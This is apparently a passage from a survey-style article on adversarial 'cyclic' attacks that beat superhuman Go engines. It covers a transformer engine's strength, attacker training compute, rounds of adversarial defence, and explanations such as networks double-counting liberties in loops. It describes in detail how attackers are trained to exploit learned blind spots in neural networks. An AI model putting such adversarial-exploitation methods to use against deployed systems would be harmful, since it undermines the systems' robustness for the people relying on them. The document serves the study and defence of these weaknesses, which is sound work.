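For comparison, the researchers also trained a 10-block convolutional network with the same settings. It learned faster than the 4-layer transformer and ended up about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which has five times as many parameters. The transformers they tried were less efficient at Go than the convolutional network.

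### How strong it is

Tseng and colleagues estimated the engine's strength from games against several KataGo networks. They used the rating scale of Go Ratings, a site that ranks professional players, on which Wang and colleagues had put Latest without search at 2,738. With 32,768 visits per move, the transformer engine was 1,125 points stronger than that, which gives it a rating of 3,863, slightly below the 3,877 that was the highest rating any person had reached by May 2024. (The project's page *Vision transformer* gives 3,877 as the engine's rating at this setting.) With 65,536 visits, the engine's estimated rating rises to 3,974, which is above the highest human rating.

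The engine depends heavily on search to reach this level. KataGo's December 2023 network has an estimated rating of 3,951 with only 64 visits, about a thousandth as many as the engine uses.

Tseng and colleagues also tested the engine against people, with 65,536 visits split over 64 search threads to make it play faster. They estimate that the extra threads lowered its rating by 126 points, to 3,848. It played 1,000 ranked games on the KGS server, mostly against people who received one to six handicap stones. Its highest rank was ninth, ahead of several KataGo bots. But strong professionals rarely play on KGS, so this result only shows that the engine is much stronger than good amateurs.

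The researchers therefore paid two professionals to play it. Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, had 90 minutes and lost by 12 points. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, had five minutes plus overtime and won the first of two games by playing the Flying Dagger opening, which the engine mishandled. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the second game and lost by 4 points. KataGo had needed hand-picked positions to learn the same opening, so the transformer had at least one known weakness of convolutional engines before anyone tried the cyclic attack on it.

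Three games are too few to confirm a rating, and an opponent who knows the Flying Dagger can start with an advantage. The results are still consistent with an engine of strong professional level. It matters little here whether the engine is slightly stronger or weaker than the best human, since the original cyclic attacker plays at a novice's level.

### Loops again

The original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer engine at 512 visits. This is similar to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, although those engines searched far more deeply. At 512 visits the transformer is well short of top-human strength, but a novice should have almost no chance against it. The project's website shows four of the attacker's wins, by 86.5 to 130.5 points, and four of its losses, by 261.5 to 337.5 points.

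Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker against the transformer, which they started with no search and raised to 2,048 visits by doubling in stages. Partway through, they noticed that the attacker was winning about 14 percentage points more often in training than in tests, because the transformer's settings differed between the two. They corrected the settings and reduced the transformer from 1,024 visits to 256. The finished attacker won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum used in training. In these games the transformer used a single search thread, the setting at which its estimated rating is 3,974.

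The fine-tuned attacker usually builds its inside group in the centre and places its other stones low around the edges. In one published game, it stakes out the centre at move 17 and completes the inside group by move 49. The engine surrounds that group, closing the loop at move 248, and soon captures it. This would normally save the loop, but the attacker builds a new group in the empty space. By move 283 the engine can no longer save its stones. The attacker captures the loop at move 335 and wins by 82.5 points.

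Pelrine also beat the engine by hand at 65,536 visits and found this easier than copying any of the attacks on the hardened KataGo networks. The inside group was a loose square like those in some of the original attacker's wins. Pelrine gave the surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so the engine could not escape by capturing one of them late in the fight. The engine resigned after 244 moves.

### What the test rules out

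These defeats show that an engine can have the cyclic weakness without a convolutional network. The flaw seems to be the same one found in convolutional engines, because the attacker trained against the transformer also beat the 10-block convolutional network, which it had never played in training.

The transformer's attacker still beats it on 13 by 13 boards, while Latest is vulnerable on boards down to 12 by 12. This is evidence against the objection that the transformer loses because 16 layers are too few to follow a long loop around the board. If that were the reason, it should do better on small boards, where loops are shorter.

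Tseng and colleagues also constructed a looped position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black is winning. Over ten trials with 512 visits, the transformer engine gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate fell to 1.7%, which is about right. The engine could therefore evaluate the rest of the position well enough, and the loop caused the error. With 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the looped position correctly, giving White a 6.5% chance.

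This is good evidence that a few more layers would not help. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the problem. Convolution may still contribute to the vulnerability. The 10-block convolutional network became vulnerable to the original attacker at a lower playing strength than the transformers did, so transformers may be slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength.

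More training of the same kind seems unlikely to fix the flaw, although the transformer had trained only briefly compared with KataGo, and for less time than its attacker if the attacker's original training is included. The engine became vulnerable early and stayed that way as it improved, and stronger versions tended to lose to the original attacker more often.

Having ruled out convolution as a necessary cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. An engine that plays only against itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails badly when they form loops. Tseng and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require a strong engine trained in some other way. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using the method behind DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego. Their results are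 also compatible with a broader weakness of deep learning.

### Mixing convolution and attention

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, alternated convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, treating every point on the board as a separate unit instead of grouping points into patches. They first compared eleven six-block networks in games against KataGo on a 9 by 9 board. The best network had two convolutional blocks, a transformer block, and then the same three again, and won 69% of its games. A purely convolutional network won 63% and a pure transformer 46%. A network with the same mix of blocks as the best one, but which started with a transformer block, won only 49%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network should pick out local patterns before it relates distant parts of the board.

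For the full-size board, Wu and colleagues trained a ten-block hybrid and a ten-block convolutional network on a million games by strong amateurs, because they had too little computing power for self-play at that size. Both networks, using search, then played the original cyclic attacker from 24 positions that already contained a loop, 30 times each. The researchers also measured how accurately the networks predicted who would own the stones in such positions, and whether they had learned to tell if a group can escape from a ladder.

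| | Convolutional network | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Games lost to the attacker | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Mean squared error on looped positions | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The hybrid is clearly better on every measure, but it still evaluates loops poorly. The networks predict ownership on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so predicting 0 for every stone, which favors neither player, would give a mean squared error of exactly 1. If the error covers only the looped stones, as its size suggests, the hybrid did no better than that. The convolutional network did much worse because it often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence.

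The lower loss rate also doesn't show how the hybrid would fare against an attacker trained to beat it. Wu and colleagues used only the original attacker. KataGo's May 2023 network beat that attacker easily too, until fine-tuning made the attack work again. They don't report how strong the hybrid is against people. The later version of the paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, repeats the results on loops and leaves new kinds of attack to future work.

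Wu and colleagues expected self-play training to make the hybrid even more robust. Tseng and colleagues' results give little support for this, since their transformer became more vulnerable as it trained.

The convolutional network in this comparison learned entirely from human games, yet it misjudged loops badly and lost most of its games from looped positions. Self-play therefore can't be the only cause of the weakness. A simpler possibility is that loops are rare in both human and self-play games, because neither people nor engines normally have a reason to make them.

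### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo switched to transformers in August 2026, and an 11-block transformer with 768 channels then became its strongest rated network. The developers describe the new models as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier ones. The inefficiency that Tseng and colleagues found therefore probably came from their particular design and limited training rather than from a general limit of transformers in Go.

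Unlike the 2024 transformer, the new networks come from a training run that includes looped positions. This may well help them judge loops better, but the 2024 results give little reason to expect the change of architecture alone to protect them.

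## What the attacks cost

Training the attackers took far less computing than training the engines they beat. Wang and colleagues measure both in V100 GPU-days, each a day of computing on one Nvidia V100, a graphics processor for data centres. Training the pass attacker took roughly a thousandth as many GPU-days as training Latest. The cyclic attacker took 14% as many by one estimate of Latest's training and 10% by another.

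### The cost of training Latest

KataGo's developers recorded the hardware for the first stage of Latest's training, which ran for 157 days and ended in June 2020. According to KataGo's training history, they used 28 GPUs for the first 14 days, 36 for the next 24 and 46 for the last 119. Of those 46, 40 played games, up to four trained the network and two tested new versions. The total in GPU-days is

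$$14\cdot 28 + 24\cdot 36 + 119\cdot 46 = 6{,}730 .$$

Volunteers then continued the training on their own machines, and there is no such record for this stage. Wang and colleagues estimated its cost from the amount of training data, which KataGo counts in rows, or single training examples. The first stage produced about 1.23 billion rows, and Latest had trained on 2.90 billion. If the volunteers' rows cost at least as much on average as the earlier ones, the total is at least

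$$\frac{2{,}898{,}845{,}681}{1{,}229{,}425{,}124}\cdot 6{,}730 \approx 15{,}870 .$$

Wang and colleagues give 15,881, a negligible difference.

Later rows probably took more compute, because the first stage began with 6-block networks, while the volunteers ran only networks of 40 blocks or more and searched more deeply. But KataGo caches network evaluations and reuses them when the search returns to the same position. David Wu told Wang and colleagues that this typically saves 20% to 50% of a search's compute. If the volunteers' games reused far more evaluations than the earlier ones, their rows could have taken less compute, and 15,881 would not be a lower bound.

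Tseng and colleagues later made a higher estimate. They based the cost of a row on the last 118.5 days of the first stage, when KataGo already used large networks. Those days took 5,451 GPU-days and produced 760.8 million rows. They added 25% for the volunteers' deeper search, which gives

$$6{,}730 + 1{,}669.4 \cdot 1.25 \cdot \frac{5{,}451}{760.8} \approx 21{,}681 ,$$

where 1,669.4 is the number of later rows in millions.

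These figures also allow a check on the cache problem. If the cache saved only 20% in the first stage and 50% afterwards, the least favourable combination in Wu's range, a million later rows would take about 5.6 GPU-days. That is slightly more than the 5.5 that Wang and colleagues assumed, so their lower bound probably holds.

### The two original attackers

Wang and colleagues trained the pass attacker with the equivalent of 12 days of computing on an A6000, a workstation graphics card. They trained the cyclic attacker on four types of GPU. Most of the computing in training goes into playing games, so they measured how fast each type generated games and used those speeds to convert the totals to V100 GPU-days.

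| Attacker | GPU-days | Share of 15,881 | Share of 21,681 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20.4 | 0.13% | 0.09% | 99.9% against Latest without search |
| Cyclic, early version | 749.6 | 4.7% | 3.5% | 64.6% against defended Latest, 4,096 visits |
| Cyclic, later version | 1,206.2 | 7.6% | 5.6% | 94% against the same |
| Cyclic, final version | 2,223.2 | 14.0% | 10.3% | 95.7% against the same |

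Almost half of the cyclic attacker's training budget went to raising its win rate in this test from 94% to 95.7%. The late training probably helped more than this test shows, because much of it was against victims with far more than 4,096 visits.

The difference in the number of games is even larger. The pass attacker trained on about 92,000 games and the cyclic attacker on 1.0 million, while Latest trained on 56.6 million. The cyclic attacker used 14% as much compute as Latest but trained on less than 2% as many games. Its games took an average of about 190 seconds of V100 time each, compared with about 24 seconds for KataGo's self-play games.

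The cyclic attacker's training games took a lot of compute because its victims searched more as the curriculum progressed, up to 131,072 visits per move by the end. The first version that could beat Latest playing without search had completed 42% of the final attacker's training steps but had used only 164 GPU-days, about 7% of the final attacker's compute. The pass attacker never trained against a victim that searched, so its games took little compute throughout.

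### The cost of a move

In play, the attacker uses 600 visits per move against as many as ten million for KataGo. Evaluating its own small network also takes about 48 times less arithmetic than evaluating Latest. But by Tseng and colleagues' estimate, about half of the 600 visits run KataGo's network instead, to predict its replies. Measured in evaluations of KataGo's network, a move by the attacker therefore costs about

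$$300 + \frac{300}{48} \approx 306 .$$

The attacker's own small network accounts for only about 2% of this total, so counting it alone would understate the total by a factor of about 49.

Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the attacker does about 13 times less computation per move than its victim. At ten million visits, it does about 33,000 times less. Against KataGo without search, the attacker does far more computation than its victim, because KataGo then needs at most eight evaluations. Training the pass attacker to its 99.9% win rate took little compute, but it used more compute per move than its victim.

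By the same calculation, the gift, atari and stall attackers did about 60% as much work per move as their victims in the 512-visit games, although they used more visits.

### Later attacks

Tseng and colleagues report the total compute used to train each later attacker, including the compute for the earlier attacker it started from. The table also shows how much training came after that starting point. Shares are percentages of the estimated compute used to train the victim.

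| Attacker | Victim | Total GPU-days | New training | Share | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned in 2023 | KataGo, May 2023 | 3,378 | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| Gift | KataGo, December 2023 | 1,865 | about 1,700 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| Continuous | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 |
| Big | KataGo, May 2024 | 3,671 | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 |
| Ninth round | Nine-round network | 7,337 | 1,005 | 26% | 59% at 4,096 |
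| Atari | Nine-round network | 1,401 | about 1,240 | 5% | 81% at 512 |
| Stall | Nine-round network | 2,434 | 211 | 9% | 91% at 512 |
| Transformer's | Transformer engine | 2,632 | 409 | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

The 9% share for the big attacker may be slightly too low. Tseng and colleagues list the May 2024 network at 41,511 GPU-days, but their formula gives about 38,300, which would make the share 10%.

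### The price after adversarial training

KataGo's training on looped positions at first greatly increased the compute needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues spent 1,155 GPU-days fine-tuning the cyclic attacker against the May 2023 network and reached a 47% win rate at 4,096 visits. About the same amount of compute had trained the original attacker from random weights to a 94% win rate against defended Latest. Fine-tuning also lowered the attacker's win rate against Latest from 97% to 56%.

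The win rate against the May 2023 network was still rising when a conference deadline ended the run. It was growing roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute, so each gain of the same size required multiplying the compute by the same factor. Wang and colleagues estimated by "rough eyeballing" that reaching 90% would take about 10,000 GPU-days of fine-tuning. That is eight times the compute the original attacker needed to reach a 94% win rate, and almost 40% of the compute used to train the May 2023 network. They thought that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might require too much compute to be practical.

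The big attacker's results suggest that forecast was too optimistic for the defence. It started from the attacker fine-tuned in 2023 and needed only 293 more GPU-days to win 75% of its games against the May 2024 network, which had trained on looped positions for a year longer. The estimate of 10,000 GPU-days was for a higher win rate against a different network, so this result doesn't directly contradict it. But the result does show that the compute needed for an attack doesn't rise steadily as KataGo trains on more looped positions.

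The compute needed also depends on which attack the training happens to produce. Fine-tuning the continuous attacker took almost four times as much compute as fine-tuning the big attacker, yet the big attacker wins more games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits (35% to 27%). Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to the continuous attacker's long curriculum and its bad luck in settling on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve.

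Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, finding attacks took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days needed for defence. No round of defence took more than 85 GPU-days. It therefore takes little compute to teach an engine to resist an attack that its developers already have. But the defender has to do this for every attack that might work, because an attacker needs only one. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for ways to train varied attackers with less compute, so that a defender could train many more of them.

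The defence did make deep search harder to beat. After 1,401 GPU-days, the atari attacker had stopped improving and won only 4% of its games against the nine-round network at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker was winning 94% at that setting after 1,206 GPU-days. At 256 visits, however, the atari attacker won more than 60% of its games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to exploit Latest.

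### What the comparison measures

Wang and colleagues compare training compute to check that the attacker did not win simply by training for longer and becoming the better player. Tseng and colleagues build on this idea by defining an engine's *training-compute robustness* as the least compute needed to train an attacker that beats it at a chosen rate while using no more compute per move than the engine does. For a win rate of 50%, this can't exceed the compute used to train the engine, since a second copy of the engine would win half its games. Any successful attack lowers this upper bound, but the true minimum remains unknown because nobody can try every way of training an attacker.

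KataGo's training history shows roughly how strong an ordinary Go program could become with the cyclic attacker's compute budget. After 64.5 days, the first stage of training had used about 2,475 GPU-days, slightly more than the attacker. The best network at that point was 395 Elo points weaker than the best one at the end of the stage, so it should win about 9% of their games at equal visits. Much of the later gain came from lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. A run planned for the smaller budget could have lowered it earlier and might have reached perhaps 28%. Latest is stronger than either network, yet the attacker won 97% of its games against it with much less search. The attacker therefore got far more wins from its budget than self-play would have.

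The cyclic attack took substantial computation in absolute terms. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a 19-day KataGo run in 2019 that used at most 28 V100s and matched ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Wang and colleagues put that run at 513 GPU-days. Training the cyclic attacker took more than four times as much computation as that run. This was a small share of the computation used to train Latest, partly because KataGo kept training long after it had passed the best human players.

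The share also leaves out most of what the attacker depends on. Wang and colleagues needed the finished victim to play against, its earlier checkpoints for the curriculum, and its network for the attacker's search. They also reused KataGo's training methods, which Wu had spent years improving. The 14% is therefore the compute needed to exploit an engine that someone else has already built and made available. It covers only that attacker's training, not other experiments such as the attacker that learned to set up seki.

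The shares in the table of later attacks are hard to compare because their denominators differ. The nine-round network's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 6,332 used for the original cyclic attacker and the first eight attackers in the series. The ninth attacker's total includes the same 6,332. If only the network's own training counted as the victim's compute, the ninth attacker's share would be 33% instead of 26%.

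The transformer's attacker has a share of 467% mainly because its victim trained so briefly. The attacker's total compute is close to that of the other attackers, and most of it went into training the original cyclic attacker. Tseng and colleagues reduced the figures for both attacker and victim to allow for inefficient settings. Training the victim actually took 1,247 GPU-days rather than the adjusted 563, and without the adjustments the share would be about 235%.

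The compute used to train KataGo has kept growing since these attacks. According to KataGo's site, its newest network in November 2026 had trained on about 6.5 billion rows, more than twice as many as the network called Latest. At the compute per row that Tseng and colleagues assumed for 2024, that would take about 66,000 GPU-days, although the newer networks may need more or less per row. The original attacker's 2,223 GPU-days would be only about 3% of this, but that attacker had already stopped beating KataGo in 2023. Nobody has published how much compute it takes to train an attacker that beats the current network.

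## What the misjudgments show about learned concepts

Human Go players have a general idea of a group that the opponent can capture, whatever the group's shape. KataGo evaluates ordinary groups better than professionals do, so it has learned something that serves the same purpose in ordinary games. The cyclic attack shows that what KataGo learned gives different results from the human idea when a group forms a loop. David Wu has proposed a detailed explanation, and Wang and colleagues have taken measurements inside the network, but nobody appears to have tested the explanation directly.

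### Confident until the capture

In games that it loses to the cyclic attacker, KataGo usually stays more than 99% sure of winning until shortly before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured this error with the cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. If KataGo gives a probability of $p$ to the result that actually occurs, the loss is

$$-\log p .$$

A 50% estimate of KataGo's chance of winning has a loss of 0.69 whoever wins. A 99% estimate has a loss of 0.01 if KataGo wins and 4.6 if it loses.

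Wang and colleagues tracked this loss for Latest with 4,096 visits, using self-play games as a baseline. In the games the attacker won, the loss was above the baseline for most of the game and came close to it only 40 to 50 moves before the end. This fits with KataGo detecting the danger just before the capture, since the games continue for some time after the capture.

Until its fatal mistake, KataGo has a winning position, and a good player who took over would win. Its estimate that it will win is wrong only as a forecast of its own later play, so much of the loss doesn't come from misjudging the board. KataGo misjudges the position itself from the fatal mistake until its estimate drops. In the traps Wang and colleagues measured, the capture came an average of six to eight moves after the mistake.

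A better test is to change only the loop. Wang and colleagues constructed a position in which swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones completes or breaks a loop. The swap does not affect the score, the best moves, or any stone's liberties or chances of survival. Yet many KataGo networks evaluate the two boards very differently.

A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board* suggested that some of the later attacks work by delaying the collapse until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. Such a delay may make a trap harder for search to find, but it can't explain the difference between these two boards, since the capture is the same number of moves away in both.

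Wu did similar tests by hand. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* had suggested that KataGo misjudges groups that surround living groups, whether or not the surrounding groups form a loop. Wu, who comments there as "polytope", replied with edited positions in which the surrounding group no longer links back to itself but the inside group still can't get out. KataGo judges these positions correctly. When the loop is intact, KataGo misjudges the position whether most of the loop's liberties are outside it or shared with the inside group.

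### Counting the same liberties again

Wu's explanation starts with how a convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. Wu compares this to the game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next.

Wu thinks training would easily lead such a network to keep running totals of liberties along connected stones. If a stone has one liberty to its north and a total of three arrives from the east, the network adds the new liberty and passes four to the west. It keeps a separate total for the other direction.

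Counting liberties by passing totals from stone to stone works if the group has no loops, because there is only one route from each liberty to any given stone. In a loop, a total can travel all the way around and return to where it started. Unless the network also tracks which liberties are already in the total, it adds them again and greatly overestimates how many the group has.

Wu describes this as a choice between two concepts that are almost indistinguishable in normal play. Let $G$ be a group and $L(s)$ the set of empty points next to stone $s$. The correct number of liberties is the size of the combined set,

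$$\Bigl|\bigcup_{s \in G} L(s)\Bigr| ,$$

in which each empty point counts once. The alternative is to add up the liberties stone by stone, never stepping straight back to the previous stone, and subtract something when an empty point touches the group on several sides. The first concept is simpler to define, but the second is simpler to compute because it needs no record of what it has already counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected points and forget to mark the ones they have visited. The code works until it meets a loop.

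The simpler method would rarely cause trouble in ordinary games. Wu estimates that large loops occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, excluding groups that are safe for other reasons. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Tiny loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are very common, but a few layers are enough to recognise the whole shape.

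In early 2023, Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and the shortage of examples were the main reasons for the error, but said there was no explicit evidence yet for the double counting.

### A ring with three liberties

An invented example shows how the totals go wrong. A ring of 24 stones has three liberties, one each next to stones 1, 9 and 17. Write $\ell_i$ for the number of liberties next to stone $i$. At every step, each stone receives a total from each side. That total is the neighbour's own liberties plus whatever the neighbour received from the same side one step earlier. After $t$ steps, the count at stone $i$ is

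$$C_i(t) = \ell_i + \sum_{k=1}^{t} \left(\ell_{i-k} + \ell_{i+k}\right).$$

In the ring, stone 24 is next to stone 1. For comparison, cut the ring between those two stones to make a line with the same three liberties. There is then nothing to add beyond either end. The counts at stone 1 are:

| Steps | Line | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 16 | 3 | 5 |
| 24 | 3 | 7 |
| 40 | 3 | 11 |

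On the line, the count reaches 3 and stays there. On the ring, the count is correct after eight steps, but then the same liberties start to arrive again from both directions. Stopping early doesn't solve this, because the line needs 16 steps to reach the correct count, and by then the ring's count is 5.

Suppose a ring with three liberties is in a capturing race against a group with five. The ring loses even if its owner moves first. With seven liberties, it would win even if the opponent moved first, so its owner could safely play elsewhere. An engine that miscounts the ring's liberties as seven would therefore ignore the danger, as KataGo does.

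Breaking the ring at one point stops the totals from circulating, which matches the results in the edited positions. A loop with one stone missing is harder to explain, because Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo treats it like a complete loop. The totals might also pass between stones that don't touch but can't be separated by the opponent. Go players consider such stones connected, and one later attack captures a loop held together by such connections.

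### Liberties or eyes

Literal miscounting of liberties can't fully explain KataGo's misjudgments, because its network receives information about liberties as an input. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero's network, gives these inputs as a reason for not studying KataGo. Wu found the same misjudgments of loops in KataGo and in Leela Zero, which doesn't have these inputs, and this suggests that the inputs don't solve the problem.

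In the comments on that study, Wu argues that a strong engine probably tracks something more useful than literal liberties. Expert players care about what Wu calls "fighting liberties", the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye. If the opponent must connect some stones before it can safely fill the other liberty, the capture takes three moves. The number can also depend on a ko or on which enemy group is in the race. KataGo's liberty inputs don't determine this number, so the network has to combine information from around the group and could still count some of it twice.

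Wu thinks the network makes the same mistake with eyes, and recommends studying eyes first. In the training data, groups with two or more eyes are almost always alive, whatever surrounds them. If the network counts part of an eye several times as the information travels around the loop, it will judge the group completely safe. A group with many liberties can still die if it has no eyes and all the groups around it are alive, so KataGo's extreme confidence fits a mistake about eyes somewhat better than one about liberties.

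Loops also make eyes harder to judge. An eye is false if some of the stones around it connect to the rest of the group only through the eye. The opponent can threaten those stones and force the owner to fill the eye. But if the stones also connect the long way around a loop, the threat fails and the eye is real. The area around the eye alone doesn't show which case applies.

When Wu wrote the first looped training positions, he included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties. According to a message that Wang and colleagues quote, he also varied the number of "'false' (but actually real) eyes". A network can't learn to judge these examples correctly by treating every loop as dangerous.

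### Activations in layer 26

Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. In Latest, each main layer produces 256 channels. Each channel is a grid with one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. They compared the activations in pairs of nearly identical positions, without search. Two channels in layer 26, which they label M4 and K15, stood out.

| Position | Change between the two boards | State of the looped group | Difference in the two channels |
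|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | Two neighbouring stones exchange colours, breaking the loop | Dead | Strong |
| From a researcher's game against KataGo | One stone changes colour, breaking the loop | Dead | Strong |
| Based on one of the attacker's games | One stone moves by one point, opening the loop | Alive | Visible, but fainter |
| The same game, with the loop already broken | The latest move changes place | No complete loop | Nothing unusual |

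When the loop was dead, breaking it changed these channels across the whole board. Wang and colleagues found no comparable difference in layer 25.

Wang and colleagues then compared nine KataGo checkpoints, with Latest in the middle and the last two trained on looped positions. They gave all nine the looped position from the researcher's game and measured how much their activations differed from Latest's at each layer. The activations differed little up to about layer 11. The newest checkpoint then began to diverge, most clearly from layers 21 and 22 onward. When they averaged the activations within each channel, both retrained checkpoints separated from the rest after layer 21. At layer 26, M4 and K15 again stood out in the comparison between Latest and the newest checkpoint.

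Training on loops therefore changed some of the same channels as breaking a loop did. This overlap suggests where the error appears, but it is only a correlation. Wang and colleagues recorded the activations but did not test whether changing them would improve KataGo's evaluation. They say the layer 26 channels may not be the root cause, since the checkpoints already differ in earlier layers.

The two channels may represent KataGo's estimate of who is winning rather than loops. Breaking a dead loop greatly changes this estimate, so any channel that carries it will change too. That could explain why the differences cover the whole board, why their sign depends on whose turn it is, and why they are fainter when the group is alive anyway. To test this, researchers could use a pair of positions without loops in which moving one stone changes the winner, but none of the four pairs is of this kind.

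*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* studied how Leela Zero evaluates ladders. It used activation patching, which replaces some of the network's activations in one position with those from another and checks whether the output changes. It found a small set of components that cause the network's judgment of whether a stone elsewhere on the board lets the fleeing group escape, and one channel near the start of the network was by far the most important.

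The same test would work for loops. Researchers could run KataGo on a looped position, replace the activations of channels M4 and K15 with those from a version where the loop is broken, and check whether the evaluation becomes correct. If it did, the error would have to pass through those channels, although it could still originate earlier.

No one appears to have published such a test, including in 2025 and 2026. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a researcher who had worked on Leela Zero wrote that another group had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. More recent work on Go networks approaches their concepts in other ways:

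- *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* maps which points a hybrid network connects with one another. One map picks out white stones across the board that survive to the end of the game. The network therefore holds some information about life and death, but the map is a single selected example and doesn't explain how the network judges a loop.
- *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) uses language models to find simple features that account for KataGo's evaluations, drawing on 200,000 positions from a game database. One feature is the difference between the two sides in the number of stones whose groups are down to two liberties or fewer. This may describe KataGo well in ordinary games. But the feature hardly changes when someone breaks a loop without changing its liberties, so it can't explain why KataGo's evaluation changes so much.

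### Architecture, rare examples and self-play

Wu attributes the misjudgments to a tendency to double-count liberties and a lack of training examples. In 2023, Wu wrote that a transformer might or might not have the same problem. The transformer engine has no convolutional layers and still loses to cyclic attacks, which weakens the part of Wu's explanation about convolution. Double-counting could still be part of the cause, because a transformer also has to combine information from different parts of a group, and it may be easier to learn to add up partial counts than to check whether they include the same liberty.

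Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, but the convolutional network trained on human games also misjudged loops. Loops are rare in both self-play and human games, which could explain why networks trained on either misjudge them.

KataGo's retraining supports this. According to Wu's comments on the essay, the network's predictions in many looped positions changed greatly within the first two months and were still improving. The network could therefore learn a lot about loops from a few examples, although the training games were still self-play.

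All four independently trained engines that Wu tested are sure that a doomed loop is safe. Double counting explains why they would all overestimate a loop's safety, and training didn't correct the mistake because it lacked examples. The lack of examples doesn't explain the mistake by itself, since it could just as well have left the engines uncertain, or worried about loops that were in no danger.

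Another commenter on the essay suggested how a limitation of the network could combine with self-play. A network that can't recognise loops in general might still learn to avoid them in the top-left corner. If an attacker then switches to the top right, the network learns to avoid loops there but forgets how to avoid them in the top left, so the attacker can switch back. In one published game after KataGo trained on looped positions, the fine-tuned attacker did move its target, from a corner to the middle of one side. But the network from the nine rounds of attack and defence did not forget how to beat earlier attackers, perhaps because its training data still included games against them.

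### One faulty rule or many

In early 2023, the essay described two possibilities. KataGo might have almost the right concept, with one or two faults that further training could remove, or it might have so many faults that an attacker could always find another.

For loops, the evidence since then favours the second possibility. The networks that Tseng and colleagues retrained seemed to learn each variant almost separately. If training had replaced one faulty counting rule with the correct one, the networks should have become better at judging all kinds of loops at once. Training probably added corrections for particular kinds of loop and left the underlying method in place.

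Wu's comments on the Leela Zero study describe liberty counting similarly. People had already found positions in which Leela Zero couldn't tell whether a large group was in atari. Wu took these as a sign that such networks learn many overlapping rules of thumb instead of one correct method. Each rule works nearly all the time, and its rare failures have little effect on training.

Ordinary capturing races come in an enormous number of forms, as Wu points out on *Beyond the Board*, and some are difficult even for professionals. Self-play covers these races reasonably well, so engines learn to judge them, but too little of that skill carries over to races that involve loops. KataGo's strength in ordinary races may therefore depend more on having seen many similar positions than on a method that works for every shape.

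Commenters on the essay also debated what this means for the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because some ways of dividing up the world are much more useful than others. Liberties look like an ideal test case, since they have a short definition and captures depend on them. The essay's author had been certain that engines would learn them robustly, and counted the result against the hypothesis. One commenter agreed, because KataGo seemed to have learned a concept that matches liberties almost everywhere in normal play but differs enough for an attacker to exploit. Another thought KataGo had nearly learned the natural concept and that training it to resist attacks would bring it closer.

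Wu answered that both ways of counting are simple and that normal games provide almost no evidence about which one is right. A small difference in how easy they are to learn can then determine which one a network learns. The debate has also been about literal liberties, but KataGo may have misjudged fighting liberties or eyes, which are harder to define. If Wu is right about the double counting, separately trained engines did learn the same concept, but it was the one that is easier to compute.

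## How strong the engines and the attackers are

The attacks are surprising because the engines are supposed to be stronger than any person and the attackers weaker than most club players. The KataGo network Latest has no published record against top professionals, so calling it superhuman depends on a chain of estimates. The estimates support this for settings at which the cyclic attack beat it. The pass attack never worked against a superhuman setting.

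### What an Elo rating assumes

A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to win about ten games for every loss. The odds multiply as the gaps add up, so if A is 400 points above B, and B is 400 points above C, A is expected to beat C about a hundred times for every loss, even if the two have never played.

This prediction is right only if strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat the players that opponent beats. Under that assumption, a researcher can place KataGo on the human scale without having it play a professional. The assumption also rules out cycles like rock-paper-scissors, because if A is rated above B and B above C, then C can't be rated above A.

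### The estimate for Latest

Wang and colleagues use the Go Ratings scale, on which the best player was rated 3,845 in 2022. Their chain of comparisons begins with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. Five of those games were against Shin Jin-seo, who has since become the world's top player.

| Step | Change | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best human player | | 3,845 |
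| ELF OpenGo's prototype network, 80,000 visits, assumed to win at least 90% against that player | +400 | 4,245 |
| ELF OpenGo's final network | +150 | 4,395 |
| KataGo's best network of 2019, 80,000 visits, treated as equal to ELF OpenGo's final one | 0 | 4,395 |
| The same KataGo network with 1,600 visits | −834 | 3,561 |
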